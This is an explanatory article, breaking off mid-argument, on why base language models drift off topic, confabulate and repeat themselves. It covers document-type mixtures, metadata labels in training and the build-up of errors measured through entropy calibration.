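# Why base language models drift off topic and make things up, and how steering helps

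## What a base model is and how it continues a prompt

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict how a document continues from its beginning. Its developers train it on an enormous number of documents, including web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude started out as base models and were then trained further to respond to users. Without that further training, a model continues any text it receives as if it were the opening of a document. The results are fluent and often strange. A base model may leave the subject of the prompt after a sentence or two, repeat one phrase until it reaches its length limit, or describe an invented career for a real person in the even tone of an encyclopedia.

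### Tokens and the training objective

Before a model can process text, software cuts the text into tokens: words, or fragments of words, from a fixed list known as the vocabulary. At each position in a document the model takes in the tokens so far and gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers score these predictions with the log loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

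$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token given one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training changes the weights a little at a time, over trillions of tokens, to lower the average.

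Predicting text very well takes more than grammar. *The persona selection model*, an essay from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of a document containing the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. To predict the rest well, a model needs some version of the multiplication algorithm. Predicting chess games, speeches by a known politician and arguments on a web forum also takes knowledge beyond grammar, so a model trained only to predict text ends up with a great deal of information in it.

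Still, the loss measures only how well the model's predictions match the documents, not whether a continuation is useful or true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the training text a line asking for a recipe comes before an actual recipe 30% of the time and before another request 70% of the time. A model that gives these two continuations probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61 at that point. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would be more useful to someone who wants a recipe, but its expected loss is 1.64. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in the text.

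### The sampling loop

A trained model outputs probabilities, and a separate program uses them to write text. The program feeds the prompt to the model, gets back a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of a document or the text reaches a length limit. The program can pick greedily, always taking the most likely token, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and at low temperatures the result is close to greedy.

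Each token the program picks becomes part of the input, on the same footing as the words the user typed. The basic loop has no step for going back to revise it. It has no outline either. Older text-generation systems planned their content first, as Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, point out, whereas current models predict token by token with no structure fixed in advance. They connect this with a tendency to keep neighbouring sentences consistent while losing hold of the whole. (That describes the procedure. A model's internal activations may still carry some information about where a sentence is heading.)

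### Continuing and answering

A base model given the line "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", an example from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024). This is a sensible prediction because the first line could easily appear in a list of similar lines. Real outputs can be odder. *How language models are trained* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, compares the base and post-trained versions of Ministral-3-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, on the same prompts. Asked to list three causes of World War I, the base model continued as if the request were a post on a homework-help site, with user names, ID numbers and timestamps from November 2013. On other prompts it added more quiz questions or repeated itself in a loop.

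Post-training changes this in stages. In supervised finetuning, developers continue the next-token training on example dialogues but count the loss only on the reply, minimising the average of $-\log p_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction})$. This stage uses far less text than pretraining. For OLMo 2, a model family with published training data and intermediate versions, *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) reports around 0.6 billion tokens against four trillion in pretraining, or less than one token for every six thousand. Many developers then add a stage in which people compare pairs of replies, and training raises the probability of the kind people preferred.

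Hewitt and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned copies of themselves using AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges which of two replies to an instruction is better. The base version of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, won 2.4% of its comparisons, and the base version of OLMo-7B won 4.7%. These scores are very low, but they measure how well the models reply to instructions, which nobody had trained the base versions to do.

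Base models are better than post-trained models at predicting text, the task they were trained for. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compares the two kinds by perplexity, the exponential of the log loss, where lower is better. The chat version of Llama-7B had a perplexity more than 4 points higher than that of its base model, and a post-trained OLMo-7B was nearly 3 points worse than its own. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models also matched recorded human behaviour more closely than their post-trained counterparts in almost every direct comparison. Post-training gives models a dependable answering style, but they lose some accuracy in predicting what people write and do.

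A base model can do some of what an assistant does. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tests two recent model families, Qwen3.5 and MiMo-V2.5, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that the model has to fix. The Qwen base model edited source code and ran tests in a large share of its attempts, but struggled mostly with recovering from mistakes and finishing the job. The MiMo base model more often kept exploring the code without making a useful edit. The base and post-trained versions worked under different set-ups, so the comparison can't isolate what post-training contributed, but it does show that the base models could already carry out parts of the workflow.

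A prompt can also make a base model act as an assistant. If the prompt is a script in which a user asks something and a helpful assistant replies, the model is still continuing a document, but the most likely next lines are a helpful reply. *The persona selection model* describes developers using base models as rudimentary assistants this way, with a prompt containing fourteen earlier conversations.

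### Chatbot text in the training data

Recent base models are no longer trained only on text that people wrote for other people, although the description so far assumes this. Šekrst counted the stock phrase "as an AI language model" in several collections of text. It never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, which predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. In Dolma v1.7, a later collection, it occurs roughly 730 times, or 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the example dialogues for supervised finetuning, it occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens.

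Seven hundred occurrences in 2.6 trillion tokens is very few, and they seem to have had a limited effect. The base version of OLMo 2 1B often wrote about AI systems, with a phrase such as "the chatbot replied" in 29% of its continuations across pretraining. But only 1.8% of its continuations had a first-person AI speaker at the end of pretraining, compared with 31.1% after supervised finetuning. Most of the first-person cases during pretraining came from prompts that had set up a story about a chatbot. So this base model had learned to write the assistant as a character when a story called for one, but it didn't usually write in that character's voice. It is a very small model, though, and Dolma v1.7 only approximates its actual training mixture.

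Developers also include this kind of text on purpose. After the main pretraining run of the Olmo 3 base model, its developers trained it on 100 billion selected tokens in a second stage called "midtraining". According to *Olmo 3* (2025), 1.1% of that mixture was chat-style instruction data, 5.0% came from Flan, an older collection of tasks phrased as instructions, and about 8% was synthetic step-by-step reasoning. The developers tried the special markers that chat systems use, but decided to join the chat messages with blank lines instead. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar use of a large collection of instructions and responses in training a recent Japanese model. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) cites studies in which instruction data at around 1% of the training samples considerably reduced the instruction tuning needed later.

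A model like that is "base" only in the sense that its developers have not yet turned it into a product. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work showing that base models refuse some harmful instructions, a behavior many people would have attributed entirely to post-training. Chatbot transcripts in the training data are a plausible source, but people also refuse requests in ordinary writing, so a refusal doesn't prove that a model was trained on chatbot text.

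*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer evidence that text about AI changes models' behaviour. The study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the training text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and part of the effect remained after post-training.

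When reading experiments on base models, it helps to check which model was used and when it was made. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) likens OpenAI's davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", metal made before atomic tests contaminated the supply, because its training text is relatively free of other models' output. Nobody outside the companies that made later base models, such as Llama and Mistral, can rule out such output in their training text. If one of these later models answers a question neatly, that may be because its pretraining included instruction data.

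### Drift, confabulation and repetition

A completion can go wrong in several ways, which the literature often groups under one name. Spataru and colleagues define semantic drift as text moving away from the subject the prompt set, with a growing loss of coherence, relevance or truthfulness. They use coherence to mean clarity, logical flow and self-consistency. Text loses relevance when it brings in unrelated or redundant material, and it loses truthfulness when it contains inventions or contradicts what is known about the world. The single label suited their purpose of finding the point where model-written biographies turn bad, but it is too broad to explain the failures, since a text can lose any of these qualities and keep the others.

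In topic drift, a completion moves away from the prompt's subject and loses only its relevance. For example, the completion that follows the request for tiramisu with a request for cake has drifted, but it contains nothing false and is coherent as a line in a list.

Confabulation, which most papers call hallucination, is a fluent false statement presented as fact, and it can stay on topic. When Spataru and colleagues had the base model LLaMa2-70B write about a sportsman named Steve Cummins, it produced one correct fact and then a string of made-up ones, including clubs on two continents. A reader who didn't know of Cummins would have no reason to doubt any particular sentence.

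Repetition is the easiest failure to spot, because the model keeps returning to the same words or sentence pattern. The definition of semantic drift treats it as a loss of relevance, since the repeated content is redundant, but a long enough loop also ruins coherence. Repetition can also combine with confabulation. In its paragraph on Queen Suthida of Thailand, the same model correctly calls her a "former flight attendant", then keeps repeating "former" and makes up that she was an actress, a model, a beauty queen, and the holder of three pageant titles.

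### Missing or unused

We can't tell from these failures alone what went wrong inside the model. We would expect a page of forum boilerplate after the World War I prompt from a model that had learned nothing about the war, but equally from one that had learned a good deal about it and gave a higher probability to text from a homework site.

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether models give the proper response to an instruction a higher probability than the response to a different instruction. Guessing would succeed half the time. The base Llama-2-7B succeeded in 80.4% of cases and the instruction-tuned version in 77.4%; for OLMo-7B the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The base models could already match responses to instructions as well as the tuned ones could. They rarely wrote such responses, most likely because they gave some other kind of text a higher probability than either response. This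 fits the team's finding that training on responses alone, without the instructions, gives a model most of the ability to follow instructions.

The test can show that a model matches responses to requests, but not that it knows the relevant facts. A model could recognize that a recipe suits a request for a recipe without knowing whether the quantities are right, and it might rank a tiramisu recipe that calls for cheddar just as high as a correct one. So when a base model produces a bad completion, we still don't know whether it lacked the information or had it but didn't use it.

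## How the prompt leaves the topic open, and how framing narrows it

A base model may not use relevant information from its training because the prompt doesn't determine what kind of text comes next. The words "The history of the lighthouse" could open an encyclopedia article, a chapter of a novel, a travel blog or a list of essay titles. Each would continue differently, and the model has to assign probabilities to the next token from a prompt that fits all of them.

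Write $d$ for the type of document. The rules of probability then give

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_d p(d \mid \text{prompt})\; p(\text{text} \mid d, \text{prompt})$$

The first factor is the probability of each document type given the prompt, and the second is the probability of the text within a document of that type. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses an equation of this form as the basis for a theory of how models learn from examples, with a hidden "concept" in place of the document type. The equation holds for the training text however one sorts the documents. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a trained network behaves this way.

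Drawing tokens one at a time from the averaged probabilities produces the same range of texts, in the same proportions, as picking a document type at random and then writing a document of that type, so a completion need not be a blend of types. On this account, the Ministral base model that turned a request about World War I into a homework-site post had started one plausible kind of page and continued it.

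### Why a perfect predictor drifts

Real documents change topic. A post about a lighthouse turns to the author's lunch, and a news story is followed by reader comments and links to other stories. Training software also packs several documents into one sequence. Unless developers prevent a model from using one document to predict the next, as Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) did in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, the model trains on text in which one document follows another on an unrelated subject.

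To illustrate how much drift this can produce, suppose the lighthouse prompt fits three types of document, each with a fixed chance of staying on topic in any one paragraph.

| Document type | Probability given the prompt | On topic in any one paragraph | On topic for five paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.590 |
| Travel blog | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.078 |
| Forum thread | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.002 |

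A perfect predictor stays on topic for one paragraph with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3, which is 69%. Weighting the last column the same way gives about 32% for five paragraphs. So about two in three completions drift off the topic of the lighthouse within the first five paragraphs, even though the predictor is perfect. A model that drifted less would match these documents less well and have a higher log loss.

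The true figure is twice the 16% you would get by multiplying five 0.69s together, because each paragraph is evidence about the type of document. After one paragraph on topic, the probability of an encyclopedia article rises from 0.50 to 0.65, and after five it reaches 0.93. If the first paragraph is off topic, that probability falls to 0.16.

Someone who wants five paragraphs about lighthouses therefore has to change the first column of numbers. If a better prompt raises the article's probability to 0.9 and leaves 0.08 for the blog and 0.02 for the thread, the chance of getting all five paragraphs on lighthouses rises from 32% to 54%. Even if the article were certain, the chance would be only 59%, because encyclopedia articles in this example sometimes drift off topic too.

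*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) makes a related separation for models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt. It splits the error into two parts:

$$\text{risk} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}$$

The Bayes gap is how far the model falls short of the best possible predictor, and better training can reduce it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains given the prompt. It is the same for every model and shrinks only as the context gets longer.

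### Near-empty prompts

Openings with almost no content show which documents a model tends to produce when the prompt hasn't narrowed the topic. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) wrote 36 such openings, six in each of six styles, including "Actually,", "Let's break this down.", "This article presents" and bare punctuation marks. They drew 16,000 completions of up to 4,096 tokens from each of 16 models, 256,000 in all, and used a language model to label each text by subject.

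All 16 models were post-trained instruct, reasoning or hybrid versions, not base models. Kwon and Zou ran them without the chat template, the fixed wrapper of role markers that normally surrounds a user's message, so the models received bare text as a base model would. Traces of post-training remained in the outputs. For example, 27.8% of the Qwen outputs that became repetitive contained a stock polite phrase such as "let me know" or "feel free to".

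The four model families differed in what they wrote. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%, so more than half of these empty openings led to technical material. The combined share for programming and mathematics was 22.7% for Qwen and 19.9% for DeepSeek. The Llama models leaned towards literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6% of their texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen's often produced multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect that the training data contained a large amount of exam material. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three labelling models chose the same category for only 63% of a sample. However, the families' main preferences appeared whichever model did the labelling.

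Even these openings weren't quite neutral. Phrases typical of research abstracts, such as "The findings demonstrate", led to more medicine and biology, while conversational phrases and bare punctuation led mostly to mathematics and programming. The mixture account predicts roughly this, since even a phrase that names no topic is more common in some kinds of document than others.

The topics a model writes about most often are a poor guide to its abilities. GPT-OSS wrote about law in under 0.2% of its texts, the lowest rate of the four families, yet Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse on legal benchmarks. This is their only example, and they ran no legal test of their own, so it is more of a caution than a measurement. It does fit the formula, because the most frequent topics depend on $p(d \mid \text{prompt})$, whereas a legal question fixes $d$ and tests what the model can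 write within it.

Some completions also ended in loops. Kwon and Zou counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repeats made up at least 5% of the output. By this measure, 6.8% of all the texts were degenerate, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. More than 96% of the loops continued to the length limit. They started late on average, about 3,000 characters in for DeepSeek and 6,300 for Qwen, when the text usually had a subject and was at least a page long. The open topic therefore does little to explain the loops, and few real documents repeat one phrase for pages.

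### Titles, sources and dates

The chat template is itself a strong frame. Kwon and Zou report that when fourteen models received the request "Write a metaphor about time." inside their templates, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without the templates, the models also compared it to mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows.

With a base model, the user has to supply the frame as ordinary text. A title narrows the subject, a source line narrows the type of document, and a date narrows the period. For example, the heading "Encyclopedia of Maritime History, fourth edition. Entry: Lighthouse" makes a travel blog post unlikely. A script in which a helpful assistant answers questions is also a frame.

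Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, made such labels part of training. They trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text in which every sequence began with a control code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or a particular web forum. A user could then keep the prompt the same and change the code. The model continued "My neighbor is" with "a jerk and I don't know what to do" under the code for a relationships forum, and with "threatening to sue me for not letting him use my pool" under the code for a legal forum. Given "A knife", it described an attack under the Horror code and a satisfactory kitchen tool under the Reviews code.

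Some of the training documents began with their web addresses, so the model also responded to addresses that users made up. Keskar and colleagues invented a CNN link about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. The 2014 link produced a story about Obama and Cameron, and the 2018 link produced one about Trump and May. The year put each story in roughly the right period but didn't make it true. The 2007 link produced a story in which Bush met Tony Blair in Downing Street in September, after Blair had left office.

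A header also cannot make up for documents missing from the training text. If someone asks for a news report dated ten years after the training data ends, the model has to extrapolate, and the date line does not control whether it draws on old news or science fiction.

CTRL was trained with its codes throughout. The evidence is mixed for ordinary base models, which were not trained with such codes. Gao and colleagues made up a fitting web address for each of ten standard tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com for one on general science, and put it in front of the questions. This barely changed the average score of a conventionally trained model with 1.6 billion parameters, which went from 55.7 to 55.8. But when the same model generated text freely after the header en.wikipedia.org, the text was less toxic than with no header.

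In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether a header can select between facts. The answer to "When does the school year start?" depends on the country, for example, but models tend to give the American one. The team collected 1,700 pairs of such questions and put the relevant country and continent in the prompt. A 3-billion-parameter base model trained without such headers shifted towards the locally correct answer on both sides of a pair in 21.4% of cases, and a 1-billion-parameter model did so in 6.0%. A header can therefore bring out a fact that a model would otherwise leave out, but at these sizes it usually doesn't. Changing the tone of a text seems to be easier.

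### Worked examples

Users can show the model a few pieces of the document they want instead of describing it. Xie and colleagues give the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Curie was also a physicist and a widow, but the first two lines make those continuations less likely.

Their theory explains why more examples help. Let $d^*$ be the type that the examples come from and $d$ any rival. After $n$ examples,

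$$\frac{p(d \mid \text{examples})}{p(d^* \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{p(d)}{p(d^*)}\; e^{\,n\, r_n(d)}, \qquad r_n(d) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(\text{examples} \mid d)}{p(\text{examples} \mid d^*)}$$

$r_n(d)$ measures how well the rival explains the examples, per example, compared with the right type. If it settles at a negative number, the rival's share shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each example is four times as probable under the right type as under the alternatives. If the right type starts at a probability of 0.10, it reaches 0.31 after one example, 0.64 after two and 0.88 after three.

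A list of examples is an unusual kind of text, however. A biography usually goes from a person's name to their nationality to their occupation, and hardly ever from one person's nationality straight to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still ends up with the right type if each example adds more information about the type than the unusual format removes. The proof assumes artificial documents with a simple statistical structure and a model that has learned their distribution exactly. In experiments on a small artificial dataset, networks did better with more examples and longer ones, though in some settings they did better with no examples than with a few.

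In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested whether real language models update in this way by asking them to predict flips of a biased coin. The models started with poor assumptions about coins, but after seeing enough flips they updated their predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The flips also affected the predictions more than an explicit statement of the bias did. If the same holds for prose, three examples of the wanted text may influence a model more than a sentence describing it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise treats the output of large models as inference over hidden concepts given the context.

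Other tests contradicted the theory. A Bayesian predictor's forecasts shouldn't move in any particular direction, on average, when it reads further data sampled from its own predictions. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a 2024 study that found language models breaking this rule on several synthetic tasks and concluded that they aren't Bayesian in general. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in the prompt. They are interested in scientific reasoning, which differs from continuing a web page. Still, it seems safest to use the mixture formula to predict only the direction in which a change of prompt will push a real model's completion, not the exact percentages.

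### Training with labels

Developers usually discard a document's address, date and author before pretraining, so the model has to infer the source from the text. Gao and colleagues kept the address and, for the first 90% of training, put it before each document in a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss counted only the document's own tokens. The last 10% of training used plain documents so that the model would also work without the address. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens, matched the average test score of a conventional model trained on 240 billion.

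Labels also had more effect on this model than on the conventional one. On a test of common-sense questions with no worked examples, it scored 54.7 without a header, 60.9 with a trivia site's address as the header, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The team ran each training experiment only once, so small differences in score may be noise.

The saving in data doesn't depend on the labels being meaningful. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a meaningless string, they got the same average score. Apparently it was enough for the labels to mark which documents belong together. Steering does need meaningful labels, because a user can guess what a made-up trivia site would contain but can't make up a meaningful random string.

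Later work only partly supports this. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained base models with 1.5 billion parameters and could not reproduce the gain from Gao's two-stage recipe. Mixing labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training did speed it up when the labels were full web addresses. When tested with five worked examples in the prompt, a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched a conventional model trained on 100 billion. With no examples, there was hardly any benefit. Broad labels for topic and format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article", didn't speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) suggests that the detail in a label matters more than its kind, since finer labels for quality and domain helped where coarse ones did not.

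The topic and format labels changed what the models wrote. One of Fan and colleagues' models completed "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" under the labels "Fashion & Beauty" and "Personal Blog". The completion began sensibly, with assassins who feared for their power, but moved on to the average Roman's wardrobe and a claim that Rome's dress code became stricter after the murder. This drifts from the topic of the original sentence but fits the "Fashion & Beauty" label.

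A label's effect on the quality of the text is less clear. GPT-4o scored completions of 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts out of ten. With a matching topic label, the label-trained model's score rose from 8.01 to 8.26 on health but fell from 5.35 to 5.23 on history. Larger gains came only when the team amplified the label's effect on the token probabilities, a technique known as classifier-free guidance. Amplification could also make the model write false statements. With the address of a medical news site as the amplified label, the model completed "Paris is known for" with a list of medical discoveries that included insulin, which was discovered in Toronto, and X-rays, which were discovered in Würzburg.

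For the questions whose answers depend on the country, Mukherjee and colleagues separated the effect of training with headers from the effect of having one in the prompt. Training with headers raised the rate of correct shifts from 21.4% to 24.1% in the larger model and from 6.0% to 7.8% in the smaller, so most of the benefit came from putting the country in the prompt. Developers of large models have still adopted labelled pretraining. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model with 11 billion active parameters, describes starting each training example with a readable line that gives its content type, language, domain and source.

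Training with labels can make a model worse at completing prompts that lack them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, measured this with 32 artificial grammars, which stood in for document types. They trained small models to continue strings from these grammars. For some models, half of the strings had labels identifying the grammar. They then tested every model without labels. Given the first five symbols of a string, a model that had never seen labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while a model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 symbols, both succeeded about 82% of the time.

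In terms of the formula, the labelled model had learned to write well once $d$ was clear, but had less training in inferring $d$ from a few symbols. The models had almost the same average loss on unlabelled text, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the problem. Short, unlabelled prompts also leave the most types open.

### What a header leaves out

The choice of fields in a header, as well as their contents, is evidence of what kind of document follows. For example, if academic papers make up 10% of a training collection, and 90% of papers but only 10% of other documents have an author line, then any author line raises the probability of an academic paper from 10% to 50%, whoever the author is. Leaving it out lowers the probability to about 1%. Adding a novelist's name to get livelier prose may therefore produce academic writing instead.

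Keskar and colleagues found that a small change to a sentence can change its most likely source. Because CTRL gives the probability of a text under each control code, they could use those probabilities to rank the likeliest sources of a sentence. For "Global warming is a lie." the top source was a forum for unpopular opinions, followed by one for conspiracy theories. Without the full stop, the top source was a forum where people ask for simple explanations.

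Developers can remove some of these unwanted inferences during training. If they blank out labels at random, as Fan and colleagues did for 10% of their data, a missing label gives the model no information about the document. A model also needs to train on some unlabelled text to work well without labels. When Gao and colleagues trained a model only on documents with web addresses and tested it without them, its average score was 50.3, compared with 55.7 for a conventional model.

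Random blanking works for web addresses because nearly every web document has one. Many documents have no known author or date, and those gaps are not random. Another model could fill them in, but that takes a lot of compute. When Gao and colleagues had a Llama model write a short topic label for every document, the labeling took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as much as training the 1.6-billion-parameter model itself. Users of an ordinary base model can't change how it was trained, so they probably do best to copy a complete header from a real document of the right kind and change only the subject and date.

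## How errors build up as a model reads its own output

Even a perfect predictor would often drift off the prompt's topic, because real documents do. Actual models also make errors, and during sampling each error becomes part of the input for later predictions. A model that predicts human text well can therefore still write text that gets worse as it goes on.

### Training on human text, writing from its own

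During training, a model predicts each token from the human-written tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. A bad prediction raises the loss, but the next prediction still starts from the correct text. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) points out that when the model writes, it has to predict from its own output.

This mismatch is called exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to text written by people. Suppose a model is writing about a lighthouse and the sampling program draws a very unlikely word, so that the lighthouse stands on "a rocky syllabus". Hardly any training document contains anything like this, so the model has little basis for predicting what follows. Its next probabilities are less accurate, which makes another odd word more likely, and the text moves further from the training data.

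Researchers disagree about how much this buildup of errors matters. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports that errors built up quickly in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a post-trained model that had learned to imitate reasoning written by larger models. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a clear effect in a model that generates audio tokens, but cites earlier experiments suggesting that the effect on text may be small.

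### Entropy calibration

One way to measure the effect is to compare how uncertain a model is about its own text with how well it predicts human text. Write $p^*$ for the distribution of human text and $\hat{p}$ for the model. The log loss and the entropy per token are

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\!\left[-\tfrac{1}{T}\log \hat{p}(y)\right], \qquad H = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \hat{p}}\!\left[-\tfrac{1}{T}\log \hat{p}(\hat{y})\right]$$

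The two formulas differ only in whether a human or the model wrote the text. A model is entropy calibrated if $H = L$. A perfect predictor always is, because its own texts have the same distribution as human ones. If $H$ is larger than $L$, the model's writing tends to be incoherent, and if $H$ is smaller, the writing tends to be repetitive. A gap means that the model is not a perfect predictor, but equality doesn't guarantee good text, since two averages can match for many reasons.

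Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that GPT-2, OpenAI's base model of that year, had a perplexity of 23.7 on real web text and 61.2 on its own generations. This means it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 24 equally likely next words when it read human text, and about 61 when it read its own. Its uncertainty on its own text started close to the level for human text and rose as the text got longer. Three other models had the same problem to different degrees. In the mildest case, perplexity was 28.1 on real text and 34.7 on the model's own.

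The same paper proves that a low log loss offers little protection. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average excess loss per token compared with a perfect predictor, and $M$ the size of the vocabulary. After a slight smoothing of the model, to rule out probabilities close to zero,

$$|L - H| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M + \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

The right-hand side grows with the length $T$. For a very good model with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound exceeds $\log M$, the highest entropy any model can have, after about 50 tokens, so it no longer rules anything out. Braverman and colleagues show that no better bound holds in general, but this is a worst case, and real models could do much better.

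### Why larger models drift almost as much

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether the problem shrinks as models grow. They used base models from four families (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories from a web forum and solutions to programming problems, with 5,000 examples of each kind. Each continuation started from 128 tokens of the human text, and the samples ran to at most 1,024 tokens. The team compared the entropy at every step with the log loss at the same position in the human text.

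The models' log loss stayed flat or fell slightly over the course of human texts, while the entropy of their own texts kept rising. This entropy rose about as fast for large models as for small ones on Wikipedia articles and stories, but more slowly for the larger models on code.

Cao and colleagues explain this with a deliberately simple model of rare tokens. The training text consists of $m$ tokens drawn independently, and the $i$-th most common token has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. The model counts them, then writes by drawing from the tokens it has seen. If it ever writes a token that it saw exactly once in training, it derails, and everything after that has an entropy higher by some amount $c$. If the chance of derailing is $q$ at each step, the expected entropy at step $t$ is

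$$H_t = H_0 + \left[1 - (1-q)^t\right]c \;\approx\; H_0 + q\,t\,c$$

where the approximation holds while $qt$ is small. With a chance of one in a thousand per token, for example, 64% of texts would have derailed by token 1,024.

More training data lowers $q$, because the model sees some of its rare tokens again. But new data also brings in new rare tokens. For a very large vocabulary, the expected share of the training text made up of tokens seen once is

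$$q \approx C_\alpha\, m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

where $C_\alpha$ depends only on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the exponent is close to zero, and extra data hardly helps. (Facts that occur only once in training also have a part in explaining confabulation.) The team measured $\alpha$ from word frequencies in each dataset and compared the predicted exponent with the one that best fitted the models' calibration errors.

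| Text | Measured α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

An exponent of −0.10 means that doubling the scale cuts the error by only 7%. To cut it by a factor of ten, developers would need ten billion times as much data. With an exponent of −0.33, doubling the scale cuts the error by about 20%, and a thousandfold increase cuts it by about a factor of ten.

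The match between prediction and measurement is encouraging, but it rests on three datasets. The formula concerns the amount of training data, but the experiments varied the number of parameters, and developers often train every size in a family on much the same text. The formula also strictly holds only when $\alpha$ is above 1, and the Wikipedia prediction falls outside that range. The slow improvement on prose is better established than the explanation for it. Newer families improved somewhat faster with size, which Cao and colleagues suspect is due to midtraining on cleaner, less varied text.

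### What rising entropy looks like on the page

Entropy is a proxy for incoherence and doesn't measure topic directly, but high-entropy text can also lose its topic. Cao and colleagues printed excerpts, sorted by entropy, from the base model Qwen2.5-14B's continuations of Wikipedia articles. One high-entropy excerpt starts with drink flavours such as Peruvian Peach, mentions "autoimmune syrups", introduces a maple syrup recipe and then turns to lemons with heart graphics. Another is a string of code fragments and broken characters.

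The low-entropy excerpts include a very long numbered list of storm names, but also a fluent, on-topic encyclopedia entry about an episode of *The Office*. The model seems to have memorised the entry.

The middle group reads best, but it isn't reliable either. In one excerpt about a game show, the show debuts on August 13 and a showcase takes place "the following evening on August 19". A measure of average uncertainty can't detect that kind of error. It would probably also miss a clean change of subject, such as a lighthouse article that turns into a well-written post about lunch. The entropy results therefore explain why long completions become incoherent, but only partly explain why they drift off topic.

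### Does one wrong token ruin the rest?

In the rare-token model, a single bad token spoils everything after it. A well-known argument about correctness makes a similar assumption. If every token has an independent probability $e$ of being wrong, and any wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, then an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

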